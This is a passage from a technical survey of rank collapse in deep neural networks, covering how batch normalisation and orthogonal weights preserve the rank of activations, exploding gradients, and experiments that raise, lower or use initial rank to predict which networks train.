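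This step relies heavily on the assumption that the stationary distribution is unique. By the same argument, a batch that starts at rank one stays at rank one, so rank-one batches have their own stationary distribution. Uniqueness can therefore hold only among batches that start with full rank, and the paper assumes this without proof.

The last step turns "more than one direction" into a rate. To leading order in b, one layer changes F on average by b²/n times

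2n² − 2F − 8 Tr(M³) + 8 Σ_i [(M²)_ii]²

Under the stationary distribution, this expression must average to zero. Let α be the average of the final sum divided by the average of Tr(M³). Then α must be below 1. Otherwise the last two terms would sum to zero or more on average, and since F is below n² when the rank exceeds one, F would keep growing, which is impossible. The average of Tr(M³) is therefore at most n²/(1 − α). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives F² ≤ n·Tr(M³), so the average of F is at most n^(3/2)/√(1 − α), and the bound on the participation ratio follows.

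Daneshmand and colleagues did not prove that α stays away from 1 as the width grows. They estimated α from simulations of 100,000 layers, where it was below 0.9 for widths above 10 and fell as the width increased. With α = 0.9 and n = 128, the theorem guarantees a participation ratio of 3.6. Their proof discards a factor of 4 in the bound on Tr(M³), and keeping it would raise the guarantee to 7.2.

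The paper also bounds the exact rank at every finite depth, but this adds little because the exact rank almost surely stays at n when the weights are continuously distributed.

### Simulations and an estimate of the constant

Daneshmand and colleagues ran simulations well beyond the conditions of the theorem. They passed Gaussian inputs through networks of width 8 to 256 and depth one million, with as many inputs as neurons. The number of eigenvalues of M above one half, averaged over depth, grew as √n, both for a wide range of skip strengths and with no skip connection. In a separate run with nearly parallel inputs, the small singular values grew quickly with depth while the largest fell, as in the two-input example.

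A rough calculation explains the square root. Suppose the batch occupies K directions, and let P be the sum of their squared shares, which is the reciprocal of the participation ratio. Each Gaussian layer without a skip connection raises P by about 1/n, as in the plain linear network. Normalisation removes a fraction of about 4/K of the excess of P over its minimum of 1/K. The two effects balance at

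P = 1/K + K/(4n)

If one more direction is added with a tiny share, normalisation multiplies that share by about 1 + 2P per layer. The random weights multiply it by about 1 − K/n, because part of the new direction's image falls along the K directions already present. The share therefore grows only if K < 2nP, which works out as K < 2√n.

A large batch should thus keep about 2√n directions, with a participation ratio of about √n, while the rest shrink exponentially relative to the largest. The balance equations for unequal shares give the same result, with α at about 0.8, consistent with the measured values below 0.9. A skip connection weakens both effects by the same factor, so it changes the speed of convergence but not the limit. The table lists these estimates for a very deep linear network of width 128.

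| Batch size | Directions kept | Participation ratio | Typical cosine between two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 16 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 128 | about 23 | 11 | 0.28 |

A plain linear network of this width has a numerical rank of one after about 2,700 layers.

Full whitening would keep all 128 directions. It multiplies the activations by M^(−1/2), which turns M into the identity matrix and gives a participation ratio of n. Batch normalisation uses only the diagonal of M, so it equalises the scale of each neuron's activations but leaves the correlations between neurons. Whitening requires computing the inverse square root of an n × n matrix at every layer and training step, and backpropagating through that computation.

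### Representations close to right angles

When the batch is much smaller than the width, batch normalisation brings different inputs close to right angles. Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach (2021), in *Batch Normalization Orthogonalizes Representations in Deep Random Networks*, proved this for linear networks with Gaussian weights and no skip connections. They rescale the matrix HᵀH of dot products between inputs to have trace 1 and measure its distance from the identity matrix divided by m. This "orthogonality gap" is zero when all the activation vectors are perpendicular and equally long. After l + 1 layers, its average is at most

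2(1 − 2a/3)^l + 3m/(a√n)

where a is a lower bound on the smallest singular value of the rescaled activations in every layer.

The existence of such a lower bound is an assumption, which held in simulations of 1,000 layers when the width grew at least in proportion to the square of the batch size. This fits the threshold K < 2√n above. The bound on the gap is loose. The smallest singular value cannot exceed 1/√m, so the second term is below 1 only if n > 9m³, or 4,608 for a batch of eight. The balance calculation gives a much smaller gap of about √(m/(4n)), or roughly 0.13 for eight inputs at width 128. In the paper's simulations, the gap fell exponentially for about 20 layers and then fluctuated around a level proportional to 1/√n, as both formulas predict.

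Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, studied very wide ReLU networks that apply batch normalisation, including subtraction of the batch mean, before each activation function. As depth grows, the cosine between the ReLU activations of any two inputs approaches about 1/π − 1/(2(m − 1)), where m is the batch size, or 0.314 for a batch of 128. The participation ratio is then about 9.4 at any large depth, compared with 1.05 after 32 layers of a plain network with He initialisation. Each ReLU still adds a component that all inputs share, but the next normalisation subtracts it, so it cannot build up.

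For large batches, each layer multiplies a small departure from this common cosine by about 0.733. The factor in a linear network, m/(m + 2), approaches 1 as the batch grows, so a ReLU network should keep more directions. Random weights of finite width n add about 1/n per layer to the squared cosine between two centred activation vectors, and the ReLU layer multiplies it by 0.733², or 0.54. The squared cosine should therefore settle near 2.2/n. For 128 inputs at width 128, this gives a centred participation ratio of about 40, compared with 11 in the linear network.

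Joudaki, Daneshmand and Bach (2022), in *On Bridging the Gap between Mean Field and Finite Width*, proved that a finite network with batch normalisation stays near the infinite-width prediction at every depth for ReLU, tanh and several other activation functions, if the width n is large compared with the square of the batch size m. The relative error in the eigenvalues has one term that decays exponentially with the depth l and another of order m/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. Without normalisation, errors grow roughly as exp(l/n). The proof assumes that the distribution of the activations converges exponentially to a single stationary one, which they conjecture but do not prove.

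Joudaki, Daneshmand and Bach also found a related effect for layer normalisation, which rescales each input's activation vector instead of each neuron's row. *On the impact of activation and normalization in obtaining isometric embeddings* (2023) uses a measure called isometry, the geometric mean of a matrix's eigenvalues divided by their arithmetic mean, which is 1 when all the eigenvalues are equal and 0 when any of them is zero. The paper proves that rescaling a set of vectors to equal length never lowers the isometry of their matrix of dot products, and multiplies it by at least 1 + (variance of the lengths)/(mean length)². The result holds for any vectors, including those in a trained network. The vectors are the columns of the activation matrix for layer normalisation and its rows for batch normalisation.

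Equalising the columns leaves the angles between inputs unchanged, so layer normalisation relies on the activation function to separate inputs. Joudaki and colleagues considered networks that apply the activation function, subtract each vector's mean and then rescale the vector. In the limit of large width, the logarithm of the isometry shrinks towards zero by a factor of at least 2 − s per layer, where s is the linear part's share of the function's variance under Gaussian input. For ReLU, s is 0.733 and the factor is about 1.27. For a linear function, s is 1 and the factor is 1, so the theorem does not guarantee convergence. Batch normalisation separates inputs even in a linear network, because rescaling rows changes the angles between columns.

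### Exploding gradients

The amplification that separates nearby inputs also enlarges gradients. In a wide ReLU network with large batches, normalisation subtracts the mean of the ReLU outputs and rescales them. The squared distance between two nearby inputs then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 1/π) ≈ 1.467 per layer, as it does with the centred ReLU in the section on modified activation functions.

Yang and colleagues showed that squared gradients grow at the same rate during backpropagation. They assumed infinite width and treated the weights in the backward pass as independent of those in the forward pass, an assumption their simulations supported. Changing the variance of the weights cannot prevent this growth, because normalisation cancels the change. Yang and colleagues also proved that squared gradients grow exponentially for any activation function under which the examples in a batch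 approach a common length and a common angle to one another, and that a linear function gives the slowest growth.

In a linear network, the growth comes from random variation in the batch variance. The derivative of the normalisation step removes one of the m − 1 directions left after centring, which multiplies the squared gradient by (m − 2)/(m − 1). Dividing by the batch variance multiplies it by (m − 1)/(m − 3) on average, because an unusually small variance enlarges the gradient more than an unusually large one reduces it. The product is (m − 2)/(m − 3). The table gives the growth rates at infinite width and the resulting increase in the length of the gradient.

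| Network | Batch size | Squared gradient, per layer | Gradient length, 32 layers | Gradient length, 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 128 | × 1.48 | × 530 | × 3 × 10⁸ |
| ReLU | 8 | × 1.79 | × 11,000 | × 4 × 10¹² |
| Linear | 128 | × 1.008 | × 1.1 | × 1.5 |
| Linear | 8 | × 1.2 | × 18 | × 9,000 |

At finite width, a linear network with a large batch should do worse than the table shows. Its activations occupy only about 2√n directions, so the normalising factors vary as they would in a much smaller batch.

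Keeping rank is therefore not enough to make a very deep network trainable. In 2019 experiments by Yang and colleagues, batch-normalised ReLU networks of width 384 failed to learn MNIST beyond about 50 layers, whatever the batch size. The limit was almost the same on CIFAR-10 and with a different optimiser. It was close to 16 times the number of layers over which the squared gradient grows by a factor of e, which for large batches comes to about 42 layers. The 32-layer networks in the Fashion-MNIST experiment were shallower than this limit.

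Networks of 10 to 50 layers trained despite large initial differences in gradient size, because the first step of training mostly removed those differences. In a normalised layer, multiplying the weights by a constant divides their gradient by the same constant. The first update made the weights of the early layers very large, which reduced their later gradients. In networks deeper than about 50 layers, it reduced these gradients too much, and the early layers hardly changed afterwards.

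Yang and colleagues increased the trainable depth by making the activation functions behave more linearly. For tanh they reduced the scale of the incoming values, and for ReLU they added a positive constant to them. They also raised ε, the small constant that prevents division by zero in the normalisation step. Networks with ε near 1, far above the usual value of about 10⁻⁵, had stable gradients and trained at large depths. However, a large ε weakens the normalisation and therefore the mechanism that separates inputs.

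Batch normalisation also makes each activation depend on the rest of the batch. Yang and colleagues passed two batches of 64 points, identical except for one point, through a deep linear network with orthogonal weights, and the batches' representations became less alike with depth. They proved that the correlation between two batches decays exponentially for any activation function that leads to this kind of common limit. In a linear network with batch size m, the correlation falls by a fraction of only about 1/(2m) per layer, or 0.4 per cent for a batch of 128. In a ReLU network with large batches it falls by about 27 per cent per layer, so a deep network soon loses the relation between batches, even though it keeps the inputs within each batch distinct. The separation of nearby inputs within a batch also produces shattered gradients in normalised networks.

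### Orthogonal weights

In *Towards Training Without Depth Limits*, Meterez, Immer and colleagues (2023) built a batch-normalised network whose gradients do not explode. The network is linear, with random orthogonal weights and a batch size equal to its width. Like the 2020 theorem, the analysis omits mean subtraction, but the paper's experiments with standard batch normalisation gave similar results.

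Orthogonal weights preserve the singular values of the activation matrix, and normalising its rows never lowers its isometry. The activations therefore move steadily towards an orthogonal matrix. Once they reach it, multiplying by orthogonal weights gives rows of equal length, so normalisation changes nothing and each layer only rotates the activations. Gaussian weights make the row lengths unequal again at every layer, so normalisation continues to amplify small changes.

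For linearly independent inputs, Meterez and colleagues proved that the average isometry gap, which is minus the logarithm of the isometry, decays exponentially with depth. The decay length they guarantee is of order n² layers or more, where n is the width. The actual decay is faster when M is close to the identity. A random rotation puts on average 2/(n + 2) of the squared deviation of M from the identity on the diagonal, and normalisation removes that part. At width 100, this reduces the gap by about 2 per cent per layer, or by a factor of e every 51 layers.

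They also proved that the average logarithm of the gradient's size has an upper bound that does not depend on depth. The bound grows as n⁵, where n is the width, so at width 100 this factor is 10¹⁰ and the bound is far too large to predict actual gradients. In simulations on CIFAR-10, the first layer's gradient stayed roughly constant as they added layers, whereas with Gaussian weights it grew exponentially.

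The guarantee fails if the inputs in a batch are linearly dependent. If a batch contains two copies of an image, their representations stay identical at every depth, but if one copy changes slightly, a deep enough network maps the two to nearly perpendicular vectors. The output is therefore extremely sensitive to the input near such a batch, and Meterez and colleagues found that gradients exploded when a batch contained repeated CIFAR-10 images. Most random batches from CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST have full rank, so the guarantee usually applies to them. But because the outputs for any full-rank batch approach right angles to one another, the angles between outputs in a very deep network of this kind no longer reflect which inputs were similar.

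A nonlinear activation function disturbs the orthogonality at every layer, and the gradients explode again. For tanh and sine, Meterez and colleagues multiplied the normalised values by a gain before applying the function. Both functions are close to the identity near zero, so a small gain makes a layer nearly linear and slows the growth of the gradients. They chose the gains so that the sum of the layers' growth rates stays bounded as depth increases. As in Deep Kernel Shaping, most layers of a very deep network must then be almost linear.

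They trained these networks on CIFAR-10 with width 100, batches of 100 and plain stochastic gradient descent. Training accuracy was nearly the same at different depths. The shaped tanh and sine networks were much more accurate than the linear one, so they were using their nonlinearity. In a tanh network with 1,000 layers, the weight matrices of the middle layers stayed almost orthogonal throughout training, even though their gradients were not negligible. The paper leaves the cause open.

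## Training runs in which the starting rank was raised, lowered or used as a predictor

Networks that start with collapsed activations often fail to train, but they usually have other faults too. In the 32-layer Fashion-MNIST network, small weights shrink the gradients at the same rate as they erase the differences between pictures. To find out whether low rank causes the failure, an experimenter has to change only the rank. Several experiments since 2020 have tried this, but most also changed something else.

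### Raising the rank before training

In 2020, Daneshmand and colleagues raised the rank of plain ReLU networks with a short pre-training step that uses no labels. Gradient steps can increase the participation ratio because it is a smooth function of the activations. For each of a set number of batches of training inputs, the algorithm takes a fixed number of steps that increase the ratio of the last hidden layer on that batch. Ordinary training then starts from the resulting weights.

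One experiment compared pre-trained networks with batch-normalised ones on CIFAR-10. All the networks had 128 neurons per layer and were trained by stochastic gradient descent, with the learning rate chosen by grid search. Extra depth slowed the pre-trained networks much less than the batch-normalised ones, and at very large depths the pre-trained networks reduced the loss faster. On Fashion-MNIST with 32 layers, networks with 75 iterations of pre-training trained better than those with 25.

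The advantage over batch normalisation is little evidence that a higher starting rank helps, because batch-normalised networks already start with a high rank. Their gradients grow exponentially with depth, which more likely explains why they fall behind. The comparison between 25 and 75 iterations of pre-training is more useful, since the longer pre-training gave both a higher rank and better training.

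The paper's main text describes maximising the participation ratio in every layer, and the Fashion-MNIST networks were pre-trained layer by layer, but the algorithm in the appendix maximises it only in the last layer. The difference matters in a fully collapsed network. Let q be the total squared size of the activations outside the leading direction, as a fraction of the squared size along it. Near collapse, the participation ratio is about 1 + 2q, and its gradient with respect to the activations is proportional to √q. In a 32-layer network with PyTorch's default weights and biases, √q at the last layer is about 10⁻¹², far below single-precision rounding error, so gradient steps on that layer's ratio alone would follow noise. The first layers still have a usable gradient, and raising their rank gives the next layer one too.

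Pre-training also changes the size of the weights. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying a weight matrix by a positive constant leaves the participation ratio unchanged. The gradient of the ratio is therefore perpendicular to the matrix, treated as a vector, so by Pythagoras's theorem every gradient step makes the matrix larger. The effect is probably stronger with biases. The default network collapses because the shared biases outweigh the weighted signal, so enlarging the weights relative to the biases is one way to raise the ratio.

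Larger weights also reduce the shrinking of backward errors, and making the default weights about 2.4 times larger would stop it completely. The pre-trained networks may therefore have trained better partly because their gradients reached the early layers. A cleaner test would start from He initialisation or rescale each matrix to its original size after pre-training.

### Lowering the rank with positive weights

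Daneshmand and colleagues also tried to make batch normalisation fail by drawing weights from the interval [0, 2/√n]. These weights have the same variance as PyTorch's default but are never negative. With them, the rank of VGG19's last hidden layer was much lower, and neither VGG19 nor ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with skip connections, could fit CIFAR-10.

Daneshmand and colleagues used this result against two other explanations, that batch normalisation helps by smoothing the loss as a function of the weights or by tuning the learning rate. They argued that if either were enough, normalised networks should train quickly from any starting weights. The result does show that batch normalisation depends on the initialisation. Their theorem suggests the same, because its proof needs weights that are symmetric about zero.

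The new interval adds 1/√n to every weight, so every neuron in a layer receives the same extra input, the sum of the incoming activations divided by √n. If the incoming activations of different neurons are uncorrelated across the batch and each has variance V, this shared input also has variance V, while the random part of the weights adds a variance of only V/3 to each neuron. Any two neurons in the layer then have a correlation of 3/4 across the batch.

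In the next layer, the incoming activations are already correlated, so their sum varies much more. At width 128, the shared input has about 88 times the variance of a single activation, and the correlation between two neurons rises to 0.996. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each neuron separately, so it cannot change the correlation between them. After two such layers, the neurons compute almost the same function, and the rest of the network receives little more than a single number for each image.

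This collapse is worse than the one in a wide ReLU network with He initialisation, because the differences between inputs lie close to one line, so subtracting the batch mean does not undo it.

The transposed weight matrices have the same large shared part, so backpropagation also sends nearly the same error to every neuron in a layer, and the neurons stay alike during training. The experiment shows that a network of nearly identical neurons does not train, but it cannot show whether low rank would also prevent training if the backward errors stayed diverse.

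### Lowering the rank with rank-one weights

Gowda and Mittal ran a much larger experiment in 2026, in which half of the networks started from weight matrices of exactly rank one, each the product of a random column and a random row. The networks had to learn a linear map between vectors of 64 numbers from 32 examples. The grid covered several depths, seven activation functions, three optimisers and both initialisations, with three random seeds, for a total of 6,804 runs.

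They counted a run as a destructive collapse if, at the end of training, its lowest-rank layer still met their two-part criterion for a complete collapse, described in the first section. This happened in 29.3 per cent of runs with PyTorch's default weights and 54.4 per cent with rank-one weights. Fewer than 2 per cent of the collapsed runs reached a training loss below 0.01.

All 2,846 collapsed runs already had a stable rank of at most 1.05 at the first measurement, one gradient step after initialisation. Training did not cause these collapses or undo them.

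Rank-one initialisation led to more collapses even though its weights have three times the variance of the default, so small weights cannot explain the result. But a rank-one weight matrix also limits the backward errors to a single direction. As with positive weights, the forward and backward signals collapsed together.

### Rank during training

In the 2020 experiments, stochastic gradient descent largely preserved the differences in rank between networks, and those that started with a higher participation ratio stayed higher throughout training. The difference was especially clear between batch-normalised networks with symmetric weights and those with positive weights. Daneshmand and colleagues concluded that the initial rank influences training speed from beginning to end.

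Rank would also stay low in a network that failed to learn for another reason, such as gradients that are tiny or carry no information about the inputs, because its weights would hardly change in any useful direction. The persistence of low rank during training is therefore weak evidence that low rank causes the failure to learn.

Networks that learn can leave a low-rank state. In the main set of 4,084 runs by Gowda and Mittal, 187 had a stable rank of 1.5 or less at some point and later recovered. Of these, 83 per cent reached a loss below 0.001, compared with 35 per cent of the runs whose rank stayed high throughout and 0.9 per cent of the collapsed runs. Runs were classed as recovered by their rank at the end of training, so learning may have caused the recovery. A second analysis used only the first quarter of training. Of the runs that had started to recover by then, 36 per cent went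 on to succeed, compared with 5 per cent of those still stuck. This comparison did not adjust for depth, optimiser or initialisation.

High rank did not guarantee success either. Networks with a rapidly oscillating sine activation almost never collapsed to rank one, yet they had the lowest success rate of any activation function. On CIFAR-10, 18 convolutional networks with this activation and 32 layers kept a high stable rank but learned nothing, because their gradients had vanished in every layer.

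### Predicting which networks train

If low rank prevents training, the rank at initialisation should predict which networks fail. Jakub and Nica tested this in 2023 using the angle between two inputs. Their algorithm starts with two inputs at right angles and applies the finite-width formula for the average of ln sin²θ once per layer, so it needs only the layer widths. They trained 45 ReLU architectures with between 2 and 50 hidden layers, ten times each, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each run lasted one epoch and used the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each weight.

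Besides their generally lower test accuracy, architectures with small predicted angles gave less consistent results from run to run, as Jakub and Nica found. The five deepest networks, with 35 to 50 layers of 40 to 75 neurons, averaged between 24 and 75 per cent on MNIST, while the best architectures exceeded 95 per cent. The worst was the network with 50 layers of 50 neurons, for which the formula in the section on He initialisation gives a final angle of about 5 degrees. (For many of the shallower networks, the published parameter counts do not match the listed widths, so the overall trend is more reliable than the individual rows.)

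The predicted angle depends only on depth and width, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from other effects of depth. The prediction also does not include the weight variance, so it cannot show whether the gradients kept their size. Training for one epoch of MNIST takes only 600 steps, so it measures how quickly a network starts to learn rather than how well it can eventually perform.

Everett (2026) varied the depth of residual networks of width 256 from 12 to 384 blocks and multiplied the standard deviation of their weights, 1/√n, by a scale between 0.5 and 4. For each combination of depth and scale, Everett measured the effective rank of the input-output Jacobian at initialisation. The outcome was the best CIFAR-10 test accuracy over Adam learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.01.

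Pre-Norm networks, whose rank levels off with depth, trained successfully for every combination. In Post-Norm networks, accuracy dropped towards 10 per cent, the level of random guessing, wherever the effective rank had fallen to 1 or 2 per cent of the width. A milder loss of rank lowered accuracy by several percentage points. The table lists the largest learning rate at which each network still reached 40 per cent accuracy.

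| Blocks | Pre-Norm, all scales | Post-Norm, scale 0.5 | Post-Norm, scale 1 | Post-Norm, scale 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 48 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| 96 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | none |
| 192 | 0.01 | 0.0003 | none | none |
| 384 | 0.01 | 0.00003 | none | none |

As depth increases, the usable learning rate shrinks well before the accuracy falls. With a scale of 0.5, the usable learning rate drops by a factor of about 300 between 12 and 384 blocks, while the best accuracy stays at 50 per cent or more. This fits the account of weak directions in the section on linear networks, where the most amplified direction limits the learning rate.

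Vanishing gradients are an unlikely explanation for the Post-Norm failures. With weight scale s, a ReLU block multiplies the squared length of a backward signal by about 1 + s⁴/2, and the normalisation step divides it by the same factor. In a wide network, the gradients therefore keep roughly the same average size at every depth while the rank falls. Neither of the 2020 interventions separated rank from gradient size in this way.

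The experiment doesn't settle which kind of rank matters, because in deep Post-Norm networks the angles between inputs shrink along with the Jacobian's rank. Everett also calls CIFAR-10 a coarse test, since a shallow network does about as well on it as a deep one. The dataset can show whether a network trains at all, but not whether it benefits from depth.

Gowda and Mittal found that rank added little to predictions of training success once the setup of a run was known. They scored each set of predictors by the probability that a model using it ranks a random successful run above a random failed one, so 0.5 is guessing. The final stable and effective ranks alone scored 0.77. The architecture, activation function, depth, optimiser and rank of the target map together scored 0.946, and adding the full history of the rank raised this only to 0.966.

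### A transformer that added rank losses did not repair

Raising the rank does not always work, even with a loss term that directly encourages it. Hofmann and Mäder trained small language models with 12 or 24 blocks and, after 1,500 steps, gradually reduced the scale of their skip connections from 1 to 0.02. The token representations in the last block collapsed to nearly one direction. The loss rose to about 7.6 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), the same as for a model that predicts tokens only from their overall frequencies. Networks that settled into this state did not recover on their own in another 4,000 steps.

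They then added two loss terms that reward a higher stable rank. The gradient of one fades as the rank approaches one, like that of the participation ratio. They designed the other so that its gradient stays constant, and this gradient reached about 9 per cent of the size of the main task's. In the main study, neither term repaired any of the eight collapsed networks, even at four times the strength, and a replication with ten more networks gave the same result.

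The added term's gradient did not reach the weights that had to change. To separate the tokens again, attention must stop averaging them, so the query and key weights, which determine where each token attends, must change. If all tokens look alike, attending to a different one changes nothing, so the task gradient on those weights is almost zero. It was below 10⁻⁶ in every block of 17 of the 18 networks, compared with at least 3 × 10⁻² in healthy ones. The added term's gradient was large in the first block, where it restored some rank, but tiny near the output, where the collapse was completed. Later blocks lost the restored rank again.

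Restoring the skip connections changes no weights directly, but when Hofmann and Mäder gradually returned their scale to 1, all 18 networks recovered their rank. Setting the scale to 1 at once raised the gradient on the query and key weights by a factor of about 10 million or more in every block, before any weight had changed. Most of the rank recovery came later, through learning. In every case, recovery needed skip connections at least 12 times as strong as those at which the collapse had begun. When the scale was restored to 0.3 immediately, four of the five 24-block networks in the main study recovered, but none did after a delay of 500 steps or more.

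The result is consistent with the pre-training experiment because the two collapses had different causes. In a plain ReLU network, the weights and biases cause the collapse, and pre-training changes them directly. In these transformers, the weak skip connection caused the collapse and stayed in place while the added terms acted. The kind of rank also differs, since the transformers' collapse was among the tokens of a sequence rather than among separate inputs.

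All 42 networks that regained their rank after Hofmann and Mäder strengthened the skip connection still ended with a loss 0.21 to 0.56 nats above that of healthy networks, perhaps partly because they had lost training time. Low rank was sometimes temporary. Of 26 healthy control networks, 24 had a stable rank below 1.5 at some point in the first 160 steps, and all had recovered by step 550. A 200-step burst at 16 times the normal learning rate lowered the rank of eight networks, but gradients still reached the query and key weights, and all eight regained their rank without intervention.

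### Low rank as a benefit

Some research treats low rank as an advantage. Work on factorised matrices from 2017 and 2019 found that gradient descent tends towards low-rank solutions, and that adding more matrices to the product strengthens this tendency. In 2023, Huh and colleagues reported in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* that deep networks in general tend towards lower-rank representations. They used this tendency to improve generalisation by replacing a weight matrix with a product of several, which doesn't change the set of functions the network can represent. Everett cites their paper and suggests that mild or moderate rank loss could help networks generalise, but in Everett's CIFAR-10 experiment moderate rank loss only reduced accuracy.

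According to Gowda and Mittal, Súkeník and colleagues showed in a 2024 paper that regularised networks can reach a lower loss with low-rank solutions than with neural collapse, in which all examples of a class share one representation. Garrod and Keating found in a 2026 paper that neural collapse persists anyway, because training can reach it from a larger range of weights.

These findings mostly concern the rank that a network reaches through training, when the surviving directions can be the ones that matter for the task, whereas at initialisation the surviving direction is random. For example, the effective rank of one convolutional network in Gowda and Mittal's study, averaged over layers, fell from 166 after the first epoch to 33 after 300, while its CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 10 to 90 per cent. Its lowest stable rank ended at 1.05, but no layer's effective rank fell below 10.

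The destructive collapses in the same study did not appear to adapt to the task. Gowda and Mittal trained networks to learn linear maps with ranks from 1 to 64, and the lowest rank of the activations did not depend on the rank of the map. If the networks had adapted to the task, they would have kept fewer directions for low-rank maps than for high-rank ones.
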